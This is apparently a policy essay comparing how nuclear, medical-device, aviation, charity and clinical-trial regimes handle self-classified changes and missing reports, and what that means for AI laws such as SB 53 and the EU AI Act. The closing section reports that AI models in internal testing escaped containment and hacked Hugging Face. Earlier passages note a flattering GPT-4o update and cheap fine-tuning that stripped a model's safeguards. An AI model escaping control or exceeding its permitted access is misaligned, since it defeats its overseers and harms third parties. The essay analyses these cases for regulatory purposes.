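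Critics suspected that Edison had shaped the design to avoid a review. The Los Angeles Times' *Edison failed to fix problems with San Onofre system, Boxer charges* (2013) describes a letter quoting Mitsubishi's report, which said that certain design changes "could impede the ability to justify" the generators without an amendment. Edison denied rejecting changes simply to avoid an amendment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials rejected some changes to crippled San Onofre generators* (2013). Mitsubishi said that none of the alternatives would have had enough effect, and its lawyer told the NRC that they might have made other parts of the design less safe, the Los Angeles Times (2013) reported. Mitsubishi's report listed the approval process "among" several difficulties. The report is good evidence that the rule influenced the design, but not that it decided the outcome.

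Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015), in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, concluded for the NRC staff that an operator may deliberately design a change so that it doesn't need approval. Industry guidance that the NRC endorses explicitly offers this option. The rationale is that a design which meets none of the criteria for requiring approval adds no more than minimal risk, so everyone benefits if engineers aim for one. But this works only if the engineers' calculations are right. At San Onofre, the designers underestimated the severity of the steam and flow conditions, so Edison applied the criteria to a design that would not perform as calculated. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it expected a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users to have a fairly subtle effect.

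It is less clear whether a full review would have caught the error. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) examined this question and whether Edison had needed an amendment at all. The inspector general found "no assurance" that the NRC had reached the correct conclusion in 2009, according to KPBS's *Inspector Faults Regulator On San Onofre Nuclear Plant Review*. A former regional head of the NRC told the investigators that the agency wouldn't approve the generators given what was now known. That judgment relied on hindsight, and Mitsubishi maintained that even a correct version of its computer code would not have predicted this kind of wear. Dapas and colleagues, who were assessing their own agency, concluded that the paperwork problems were tangential to the leak. Their technical point is sound, because a reviewer who relied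 on the same calculations could easily have made the same mistake.

The inquiries did find errors in how Edison had classified the change. At least 14 calculation methods in the safety report had changed with the new generators, but Edison's initial screening mentioned none of them. Edison had also assessed a switch between computer programs under the wrong part of the rule, which the NRC treated as a minor violation. The inspectors had missed these weaknesses in 2009. According to Dapas and colleagues, the inspector general also found that NRC staff had not always reviewed the plant's safety-report updates within the 90 days set by the agency's procedures.

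Edison did not hide the generators, and the NRC found in 2012 that it had supplied all the information the regulations required about the design changes. At San Onofre, the NRC had an inspector based at the plant, a detailed rule and a written evaluation that officials could read, which is much more than AI regulators would start with.

### Heart devices with fifty supplements

Makers of medical devices in the United States decide for themselves whether most changes need another review. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most moderate-risk devices through a process called 510(k), which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and it uses flowcharts in the FDA's guidance to decide whether a change qualifies. If the maker decides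 that no new clearance is needed, it puts a memo in its own files and sells the changed device. The FDA normally sees the memo only if it inspects the company.

In 2010, Olympus began selling a redesigned duodenoscope, a flexible tube that doctors pass down the throat to treat the bile ducts. The company had sealed a channel near the tip and decided that the change didn't need new FDA clearance. By 2014 the FDA had decided otherwise, but it let hospitals keep using the device while it reviewed the application. In *Preventable Tragedies* (2016), staff of the US Senate's health committee linked sealed-channel duodenoscopes from three makers to at least 25 outbreaks of resistant infections, which sickened at least 250 patients worldwide. The FDA might also have missed the problem with cleaning the device in 2010, but because of Olympus's decision, nobody at the agency looked at the new design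 before hospitals started using it.

High-risk devices such as pacemakers need a full premarket approval. If the maker later changes the device in a way that affects safety or effectiveness, it must file a supplement and get FDA approval for it. *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) traced every such approval for implanted heart devices from 1979 to 2012. There were 77 original approvals and 5,829 supplements, with a median of 50 supplements per original approval. Many supplements covered only manufacturing, but 37% changed the device's design, an average of about 28 per original approval. A typical approval stayed active through supplements for 15 years.

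The FDA reviewed all of these supplements, so the makers had reported the changes. But the agency asked for much less evidence than it had for the original device. From 2010 to 2012, only 15 of 64 supplements in a category meant for significant changes included new data from patients.

One supplement in 2004 covered Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a thinner version of the wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart. Medtronic had not tested it in a clinical trial before approval. The wires fractured too often, and Medtronic withdrew the product in 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000 of them. This case doesn't show that supplements are usually dangerous. A laboratory test may be enough for a new battery, and patients benefit from getting improvements early. Still, the average device in the study was very different from the version that went through the full examination, and the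 FDA had mostly reviewed the changes one at a time.

### How Boeing enlarged MCAS

Similarly, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified Boeing's 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX 8 in March 2017 by amending that certificate. The FAA authorises Boeing employees to do much of the checking on its behalf.

The MAX had larger engines, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. In the first version, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS measured the aircraft's angle with a single sensor, and it could activate repeatedly if that sensor was wrong.

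The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents detailing this revision (*Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft*, 2020). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the revision, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need told the inspector general that they did not. Faulty sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS before two MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

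Boeing had a financial reason to class MCAS as minor. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by staff of the House transportation committee, cites notes from a 2013 Boeing meeting warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and more pilot training. It also describes Boeing's promise to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. On an order of 200 aircraft, the discount alone would come to $200 million. These expenses add to R, the cost of reporting in the earlier calculation.

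The crashes had other causes too, including maintenance errors on the first aircraft and Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. A certification engineer who knew about the 2.5 degrees might not have insisted on a second sensor. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through unconnected groups. The FAA had been told about the larger MCAS, but the people who had assessed the smaller one hadn't. A rule therefore has to specify which officials learn of a change and what earlier judgement they must reconsider.

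### What AI laws count as a modification

AI laws leave this decision to the developer even more openly. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the central part of SB 53, requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. It doesn't define that phrase, but it requires each large developer to explain in its frontier framework how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough" to require a report. A California Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures themselves.

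A large developer must comply with the framework it writes and may not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. If it promised a new report whenever a model's score on a biological-weapons test rose by at least two points, it would break the law by ignoring a three-point rise. But it could instead promise a report whenever its safety team considers a change significant. The state would find it very hard to prove that a developer had broken that promise, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so they don't have to publish any criterion for reporting changes.

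The EU's Code of Practice gives more guidance. Under Measure 7.6, a developer that has signed the Code's safety chapter must update its model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Examples include giving the model more tools or more computing power when it answers. The developer must finish the new assessment before it puts a deliberate change of this kind on the market. For the most capable models, the Code also calls for an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed. This deadline can bring in changes that the developer wrongly decided not to report, but six months is a long time for a product that changes every two weeks.

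The EU AI Act uses a different definition for the AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 3(23), a change is a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The exemption for planned changes lets providers get routine updates approved in advance, but they usually carry out the first assessment themselves, so they have a reason to describe their plans broadly.

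The definition is especially hard to apply to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using outside tools and may adapt as they go. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance on changes in behaviour during use. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways the provider can't trace. On this reading, a provider can't claim to have planned for a change it is unable to detect.

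The Commission sets a numerical threshold for one kind of change, the modification of someone else's general-purpose model. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a company that makes such a modification takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. An official can check this against computing records without deciding what "substantial" means.

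Computing power is a poor measure of danger. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) shows that training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, removed many of its safeguards. A company could do this to a large model thousands of times without approaching the Commission's threshold. The threshold also doesn't help with the original developer's updates, because the guidelines treat that developer's later training as part of the same model's life. The developer still has to judge whether a change is material.

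*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that a government agency using an AI system should go through a new public process when an update effectively amends the legal rule that the system applies. This test depends on the update's effect, not on how much of the software changed. It suits a system that decides benefit claims, where two versions can give different answers to the same claim. It would be harder to use for a chatbot, which applies no particular rule.

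### Systems that are never released

All of these rules are weaker when a company uses a model only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how laws and proposals from 2025 treat such models. Developers use these models to write code, run experiments and help build later models. Some internal versions lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and some can change the company's own software or start training runs.

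A public release gives everybody a date and a version to refer to, but an internal model may go from an experiment to something the company depends on without anyone deciding to deploy it. Staff may fine-tune it every week, connect it to other models or copy it into several variants that then develop separately. An internal model also has no customers, who would discourage such constant change because they want a stable product.

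Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January. Throughout February, staff fine-tune it daily, add tools and change how they use it. By March it may have very different abilities, but if each change is immaterial under the company's own criteria, the company has no duty to disclose anything between January and March. In California, the next scheduled document is a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, which the developer sends to the state's emergency office every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The state doesn't get the test results behind the summary, and the assessment might still be the one from January.

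SB 53 calls for large developers to review their risk assessments before deploying a model or using it "extensively internally", but it doesn't define "extensively". The word could refer to how many employees use the model, how long they have used it, or how much the company relies on its work. The EU's Code covers a model's whole life in principle, but the detailed model report is due only when the model goes on the market. Kwon and Casper find that for a model that stays inside the company, regulators mostly receive the general framework and reports of serious incidents.

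Their paper is partly out of date, because New York amended its law two months later. It analyses legal texts and gives no evidence that any company has used these gaps to avoid a report, but the gaps make misuse hard to discover. Boeing's engineers and FAA test pilots both knew about a change that the FAA's certification engineers missed. A change that only one company's staff know about is even less likely to reach the right official.

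Kwon and Casper suggest requiring a new assessment based on what the model can do or what the company uses it for, for example if it can work autonomously beyond set limits or starts running a new high-stakes process. They also suggest requiring companies to log every modification for an auditor to read later. They acknowledge that developers could train models to do well on whichever tests the rule relies on, and that regulators would need staff who can interpret the logs.

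### How small steps add up

A developer can classify every change honestly and still end up with a model far different from the one the regulator approved. Suppose it must report any update that raises the model's score on a test of hacking ability by at least 2 points, and it makes ten updates that each add 1.5 points. If it compares each update only with the previous version, it never has to report, even though the score rises by 15 points in total. It would have to report the second update if it compared each one with the approved version, because the total gain would by then be 3 points.

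If the regulator then approves the new version and uses it as the next snapshot, the developer will report at every second update, and the regulator will review the model five times in all. But the model can still gain all 15 points, because the regulator might accept another 3 points at each review. Something like this happened with the heart devices. A regulator that wants to stop the drift also needs a fixed limit that no series of approvals can exceed.

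Comparing with the approved snapshot also makes gradual change easier to measure. If a model answers about half the questions correctly on a 1,000-question test, chance alone will typically move its score by about 1.6 points. A developer that compares each version only with the previous one could therefore sincerely dismiss ten 1.5-point gains in a row as luck. A comparison with the snapshot would show a total gain of 15 points, which the developer could hardly miss.

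The table shows what each rule compares a change with.

| Rule | Who first classifies the change | What the change is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.59 (nuclear plants) | Operator | The safety report as updated, including changes the operator cleared itself |
| 510(k) (moderate-risk devices) | Maker | The version the FDA last cleared, counting all changes since |
| Premarket approval supplement (high-risk devices) | Maker, then the FDA reviews | Usually the current device, including earlier supplements |
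| California, SB 53 | Developer, under its own criteria | Not specified |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 7.6 | Developer | The risk justification in the existing model report |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(23) | Provider | The first conformity assessment |

The nuclear rule allows some drift but slows it. When an operator clears a change itself, the change becomes part of the safety report that the operator compares the next change against. The NRC limits how much a single change may raise the calculated radiation dose from an accident. The increase cannot exceed 10% of the gap between the current dose and the legal limit, and must also stay within any stricter guideline for that accident.

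Suppose the calculated dose to the thyroid is 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose), the limit is 300 and no stricter guideline applies. The gap is 275, so the first change may add 27.5 rem. The gap is then 247.5, so the next may add only 24.75. After n changes of the largest permitted size, the dose is

300 − 275 × 0.9ⁿ

After ten changes the dose is about 204 rem, roughly eight times the starting value, and the NRC has not had to approve any of them in advance. But the dose never reaches 300, because every step is smaller than the one before. The rule becomes strict near the limit. In one of the NRC's examples, a change raises the dose to control-room staff from 4 to 4.5 rem. The operator needs approval because the limit is 5 rem and the operator may add only 0.1 without it.

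An AI rule could copy this if regulators agreed on a limit and a way to measure the distance from it. For example, a regulator might decide that no public model may complete more than 50% of a set of simulated cyberattacks. An update that took a model from 10% to 13% would then not need prior approval, but one that took it from 45% to 48% would. But no regulator has set such a limit for most dangerous abilities, and test scores measure danger much less directly than a radiation dose does.

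Operators can make the wrong comparison even under a good rule. Dapas and colleagues found a sentence in the NRC-endorsed guidance that seemed to let operators compare a revised method of calculation with "the previous revision of the same methodology". The rule requires comparing it with the version in the safety report, which may be much older. Edison had quoted a passage from this guidance in its evaluation. The NRC staff concluded that the misleading sentence did not cause the other shortcomings and that correct wording would not have revealed the design error. But the NRC had endorsed the guidance in 2000, and its staff found the sentence only while reviewing San Onofre.

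The California statute lets the developer choose which version to compare a change against. It refers to a modified version of "an existing frontier model", which could mean the version in the last transparency report or the version customers were using yesterday. Measure 7.6 is better here because the developer has to ask whether the justification in its existing report still holds, and ten small changes can together undermine that justification. Kwon and Casper worry that a developer will still assess each change in isolation. It could, but that would be a strained reading of the Code, and the AI Office could reject it.

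### Why developers still need some discretion

A strict rule requiring approval before changes could delay safety fixes. When OpenAI discovered that GPT-4o had become too flattering, it edited the system prompt the same night. If that edit had first needed a 30-day review, users would have had the faulty version for another month. A developer that finds a way around its model's refusals should be able to block it the same day.

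A strict rule could also overwhelm the regulator. Suppose ten developers each make 1,000 changes a year to their models, prompts, filters and tools, and an official needs 40 hours to review each change. The reviews would take 400,000 hours a year, the work of about 200 full-time officials, and most of the changes would be trivial. Companies commenting on the NRC's 1999 revision similarly warned that a broad definition of "change" would force them to evaluate even trivial additions to a plant. Officials who read thousands of reports on trivial changes may also overlook an important one.

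Developers also know more than any legislature about which changes matter. A list of reportable changes written in 2022 would probably have included retraining but left out changes in how much computing power a model uses for each answer. Increasing that computing power has since become one of the main ways to improve models.

These are good reasons to let developers act before anybody approves a change, but much weaker reasons to let them decide in private that a change is minor and keep no record of the decision. A nuclear operator has as much discretion over most changes as an AI developer, but it must write down its reasoning each time, keep the document and send the regulator a summary. Those records allowed the inspector general to reconstruct Edison's decision years later and find the 14 missing methods. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to record why it classed an update as minor.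 If that update did harm, an investigator in California might be unable to establish whether anyone at the company had considered the question.

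## Reports that are missing, late or false

Even when a rule clearly requires a report, the report may never arrive, arrive too late for the regulator to act, or be wrong. Researchers have counted such failures among charities, companies, clinical trials and medical devices. Counting missing reports requires a list of everyone who had to file one, which AI regulators mostly don't have.

### Charities that never file

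The smallest US charities did not have to file an annual return until the Pension Protection Act of 2006 created an electronic postcard, Form 990-N, for them. Under the same Act, any exempt organisation that has to file but files nothing for three years in a row automatically loses its tax-exempt status on the due date of the third return, and its name goes on a public list, according to the IRS's *Automatic revocation of exemption*.

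The National Taxpayer Advocate's 2012 *Overextended IRS Resources and IRS Errors in the Automatic Revocation and Reinstatement* reported that the list held 443,441 organisations by 9 August that year. The number probably overstates how many working charities ignored the rule. By November, only about 27,000 of the listed organisations, or 6%, had applied to get their status back. The 12-page form and fee of at least $100 may have put some off, but a charity that depended on deductible gifts had a good reason to apply. Many of the other 94% had probably closed years earlier without telling the IRS.

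Others may not have known they had to file. More than 72,000 of the listed organisations were local branches or other group members that shared a parent body's exemption, and IRS officials doubted that all of them understood the filing requirements.

The IRS found that it had listed more than 2,270 organisations by mistake, and another 300 to 400 came forward on their own. Together they made up about 0.6% of the list. The most common cause was IRS software that failed to match a branch with its parent's group return when the two had different accounting years. One wrongly listed organisation lost a gift because the donor relied on IRS records. Arizent's *House Democrats blast IRS for revoking tax-exempt status of 28K charities* reports that in 2020 the IRS moved a May filing deadline to July because of the pandemic but still revoked organisations' tax-exempt status as of 15 May. A regulator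 that automatically penalises missing reports therefore needs accurate records of its own.

The IRS approved about 15,000 charities on its new short form between August and December 2014. By May 2018, about a third of them had lost their status for not filing, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *A Problem of the IRS's Own Making*. These approvals were recent, so old, forgotten organisations can't explain the losses. A charity loses its status after missing three annual returns in a row. One that used the calendar year and never filed would have missed its third deadline in May 2017, while one that filed its first return and then stopped would have kept its status until May 2018. So most of those that had lost their status had probably never filed a return.

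These charities had been in touch with the IRS less than four years earlier. Some founders probably gave up on the project, and others forgot to report. They are unlikely to have been avoiding the effort or hiding something, because the postcard most of the charities owed takes a few minutes to fill in and requires no embarrassing information. The IRS could tell from the missing postcards that something had gone wrong with the paperwork, but could learn almost nothing about what the charities were doing.

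### Companies that skip a public report

A benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law consider society and the environment as well as shareholders. Most states with benefit corporation laws also require these companies to report publicly and regularly on the good they have done, measured against an outside standard. Murray checked in July 2014 how many companies had published a report (*An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, 2015).

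The sample came from Virginia, New York, California and Hawaii, the only states with early benefit corporation laws where companies' formation dates were freely available. It contained 123 companies formed by the end of 2012, of which 100 were still active. Murray searched every page of the websites of the 76 active companies that had one and wrote to the other 24. He sent all the messages within a week, because managers in this small field talk to each other and might have rushed to write reports once they heard about the study.

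Murray had guessed that 30% to 60% would comply, but found reports from only eight of the 100 companies. Of the 24 companies without a website, 22 did not answer and two admitted they had no report. Leaving out those 22 raises the compliance rate only to about 10%. Some of those 22 may have been active only on paper, but the law has no exception for such companies.

Murray suggests several explanations. The law was new, and even corporate lawyers often didn't know its details. One manager said the company had not written a report because it had no revenue yet, although the law has no such exception. Most of the companies were small, while larger ones such as Patagonia did publish. None of the four states required companies to file the report with the state or set a specific penalty for skipping it. The report is partly meant to inform customers, but they had no right to sue.

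This matters slightly for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires a report only every two years, and the company must send it to shareholders but doesn't have to publish it unless its governing documents require it. The legal form therefore guarantees outsiders very little information about either company.

### Clinical trials without results

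US law requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post the results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. Sponsors register a trial before they have results, so anyone can work out which results are due.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), used the registry for this purpose. On 16 September 2019 it held 316,342 trials. They removed the trials the law did not cover, those whose results were not yet due, and 666 with an official extension, which left 4,209. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of these (40.9%), late for 964, and not at all for 1,523 (36%).

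The results may exist elsewhere, for example in a journal, but the law also requires them on the registry. If anything, the method favours the sponsors, because DeVito and colleagues left out trials whose status was unclear and assumed the latest possible day when a completion date didn't include one.

The most experienced sponsors, those with the most registered trials, had about 17 times the odds of posting results that the smallest sponsors had, after adjustment for other differences. If the smallest sponsors had posted results for half of their trials, odds 17 times as high would mean a rate of about 94% for the most experienced. Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and similar sponsors. The US government did worst, meeting the deadline for 31.4% of its own trials.

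This pattern suggests that many sponsors were willing to report but lacked the staff or knowledge to do so. However, among overdue trials, those sponsored by companies were more likely than others to stay unreported. Some of those companies may have gone out of business, but others may have preferred not to publish.

A few researchers go further and hide that a report is due. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier work by Jones and colleagues, who found that some researchers purposely left finished trials marked as "ongoing". A count like DeVito's can miss such a trial, because the registry shows no overdue report.

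Sponsors could see that they were unlikely to be fined for failing to report. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but DeVito and colleagues found no public record that the FDA had ever imposed one. In the formula R ≤ p(F + L), the chance of discovery p was close to 1, because anyone could look up an overdue trial, but the expected fine F was close to zero.

Even so, a legal duty may have some effect without penalties. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that reached their main completion date between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had posted summary results on the registry for 46% of them, compared with 77% in an earlier study of trials covered by a US reporting mandate. The comparison is rough because the mandates apply to different kinds of trials and sponsors. It is still encouraging for AI laws with weak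 fines, since some sponsors apparently report simply because the law requires it.

Newer counts are a little better, but not good. In March 2026 the FDA contacted more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about over 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results or had not cleared quality review (Wicks and Clissold, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, 2026). An FDA analysis had found no results for 29.6% of eligible studies (Clinical Leader, *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results*, 2026), which is lower than the 36% in 2019, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of trials. The FDA said that companies and researchers often fail to disclose negative results, which makes drug development look more successful than it is. In Europe, an academic study found that half of all medicine trials were breaking a new transparency law (Bruckner, *European Medicines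 Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, 2026).

### Injury reports that arrive late

A medical device manufacturer must normally tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device malfunctioned or may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined reports that manufacturers sent between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, it compared the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

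| Time between the two dates | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, states that more than 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but that figure seems to count every undated report as late. The release's breakdown gives 600,497 late reports, or 16% of the reports with usable dates. The late reports included 1,004 of deaths and 198,051 of injuries.

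Two-thirds of the late reports were more than six months old when the FDA received them. Reports on high-risk devices were late more often than reports on low-risk devices (22.4% versus 6.9%). Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of all late reports.

A count of late reports can be misleading. BD, one of the manufacturers with the most late reports, went back through 2 million service records dating from 2018 after an FDA inspection in March 2020 and found events it had not reported, a spokesperson told MedTech Dive. By this account, the reports were late because BD had failed to check its own records for reportable events, not because it had held back customers' complaints. A competitor that never searched its old records would have fewer late reports.

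The measure also depends on a date the maker supplies. A company that learned of an injury in January but wrote "June" on the form would appear to be on time. Everhart and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they could not tell why reports were late or whether the delays harmed patients.

Long delays can hide a serious problem. In 2021 Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines because foam inside them broke down. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica later found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before it told the FDA.

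Companies also deliver whole studies late. The FDA lets companies finish some safety or effectiveness studies after approval so that drugs and devices reach patients sooner. Many of these studies are behind schedule or overdue, according to *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026). A company already selling its product has much less reason to hurry than one still waiting for approval.

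### Charities with no fundraising costs

False reports are harder to count than missing ones because they look like any other report. Researchers have found ways to count them for Form 990, on which US charities divide their spending between programmes, administration and fundraising. Donors often prefer charities that spend most of their money on programmes. A charity that spends $750,000 on programmes, $100,000 on administration and $150,000 on fundraising can raise its apparent programme share from 75% to 90% by reporting the fundraising as programme spending.

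The Urban Institute and Indiana University's Nonprofit Overhead Cost Project (2004) found that 37% of charities with at least $50,000 in private donations reported no fundraising costs. Some of these reports are accurate, since a charity may rely on one founder's gifts or have volunteers do its fundraising. But it is difficult to believe that more than a third of these charities raised that much money without spending anything to do it.

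Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman (2006), in *Expense Misreporting in Nonprofit Organizations*, tested whether such zeros were real, in part by comparing charities' tax returns with their audited accounts. They concluded that misreporting explained at least some of the zeros. Misreporting was associated with managers' incentives to look efficient and was less likely when a charity used an outside accountant.

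A comparison of this kind gives a minimum number of wrong reports. Suppose 100 charities report zero fundraising costs, but the audited accounts of 40 of them show some. If the audits are right, at least 40 returns are wrong. The other 60 could also be wrong, because the same staff supplied the figures for both documents and could have repeated a mistake or a lie. Volkswagen's application, for example, was false even though it agreed with the company's laboratory results.

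The second source is therefore more useful when somebody else produces it. In *Misreporting Fundraising*, Keating, Parsons and Roberts (2008) compared charities' tax returns with the reports that professional telemarketers file with state regulators about their campaigns for those charities. They found that many charities had left out the telemarketers' fees or put them in the wrong place. Similarly, West Virginia University's road tests of Volkswagen's cars worked because Volkswagen had no control over the equipment.

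Some reports contain a contradiction. Device makers often file a patient's death under "injury" or "malfunction", according to MedTech Dive's account of the BMJ paper. A person who reads the maker's description of the event can notice that the patient died, but a regulator that only counts entries under "death" will miss the death.

A discrepancy needs explaining, but it rarely shows that anybody lied. In AI, it may not even be an error, as with the conflicting test results for GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders often can't check for discrepancies at all, because developers rarely name the exact model snapshot they evaluated.

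### Ignorance, neglect and deceit

The right response to a missing, late or false report depends on the reason for it. If the IRS had treated every organisation on its revocation list as fraudulent, it would have spent most of its time on defunct clubs. But a sponsor that is hiding a failed trial can ignore the FDA's reminders if the agency does nothing more.

| Reason for the failure | Example | What would help |
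|---|---|---|
| The company doesn't know about the duty | The benefit corporation that thought it needed revenue first | Registration, reminders and simpler forms |
| The company doesn't know about the event | BD's unexamined service records | A duty to keep logs and search them |
| The company knows but never gets round to it | Probably many overdue trials | Small penalties that start automatically |
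| The company thinks the rule doesn't apply | OpenAI's view of GPT-4.1, described below | A more precise rule, or a ruling from the regulator |
| The company hides the truth | Finished trials still marked as ongoing | Independent sources, whistleblowers and heavy penalties |

Regulators usually can't observe a sponsor's motives, but a reminder is an easy way to look for clues. If a sponsor posts its results within weeks of the FDA's letter, it had probably forgotten or didn't know it had to, and the FDA can concentrate on the sponsors that still don't answer. By October 2026 the agency had gone further and sent formal noncompliance letters to at least two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

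Careless bookkeepers should overstate fundraising costs about as often as they understate them, so if nearly all the errors make charities look more efficient, carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

The few companies that develop the most capable AI models are rich and have lawyers who read the statutes, so they can't plausibly claim ignorance of a reporting duty. They resemble the large trial sponsors more than the small charities, and a regulator should expect them to file. But they can easily fail to notice the event itself, as xAI did with the old instructions in Grok's prompt and Anthropic did with most of its model's visa applications. Reminders and larger fines don't help much when a company hasn't noticed an event, but a duty to monitor its systems and search the logs might.

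### AI models released without a system card

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google, OpenAI and xAI promised to be open about how they handle severe risks. Each then released a major model without a system card. In 2025, no law in the US or the EU set a deadline for publishing one.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and described it as experimental. Google published a short model card three weeks later, on 16 April. Outside experts complained that the card contained few details and did not mention Google's frontier framework.

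OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 and never published a system card for it. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was "not a frontier model". The omission was deliberate and openly disclosed, but OpenAI had decided for itself which of its models needed a report.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card on about 20 August, six weeks later. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. A missing card therefore doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests. It does mean that customers used the model for six weeks without seeing the results, a long time for a product that may be obsolete within a year.

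California's SB 53 would require a transparency report for these releases by the time of deployment. The law exempts models that a developer shares mainly for development or evaluation, so Google might have claimed the exemption by citing Gemini 2.5 Pro's "experimental" label. That argument would have been weak, because the public was using the model for ordinary work.

Under California's new law, whether OpenAI had to publish a report on GPT-4.1 would depend on whether the model's training passed 10²⁶ operations, rather than on OpenAI's own definition of a frontier model. OpenAI has not published the figure, which could well be lower, and in that case the law would not have required a report. The EU's lower threshold would be more likely to cover the model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, so a six-week delay in reporting on that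 model would have violated California's law.

The duty's effect on behaviour is unclear. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes unflattering findings, but OpenAI published critical findings in some of its cards before SB 53 existed, and complainants have already accused it of breaking the law. Late reports are at least easier to recognise now, because the law sets a deadline.

But nobody can yet calculate a compliance rate like DeVito's for AI developers. California publishes no list of the models above its threshold, and developers often keep the number of operations secret. From January 2027, developers will have to file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, giving those states a list of companies, but not of their models or updates. The clinical trial registry works because sponsors announce each trial before anyone knows how it will turn out. If developers had to register each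 new snapshot on the day they put it into use, anyone could count the missing reports. A developer could still leave a snapshot off the register, but outsiders might notice the unregistered snapshot from the model's answers.

A report can also arrive on time but contain almost no information. California requires so little in its basic report that readers could learn less from it than they did from Google's late model card.

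### An escape that no rule covered

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. California's law did not require OpenAI to tell anyone, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that state officials later said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

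California, like Illinois, counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and these models had not hurt anyone. That threshold works badly for an escaped AI model, because the escape is a warning that regulators would want to hear about before anyone gets hurt. It fits a factory accident, where the injury is usually the first sign of trouble.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blames Governor Gavin Newsom for vetoing an earlier, stricter bill in 2024. That bill would have covered a model that acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if it injured no one. Lawyers could have argued about whether the Hugging Face hack met that standard, but OpenAI would have had to consider the question.

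The public learned about the hack because OpenAI disclosed it, even though the news was embarrassing and the company faced no fine for staying silent. This is evidence for voluntary reporting. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes. Grossman's theory predicts something like this, because once one company admits a problem that its rivals might share, their silence looks suspicious. OpenAI had opposed the first version of California's law and declined to support the second until Newsom signed it, but after disclosing the hack it asked the state for a stricter one.

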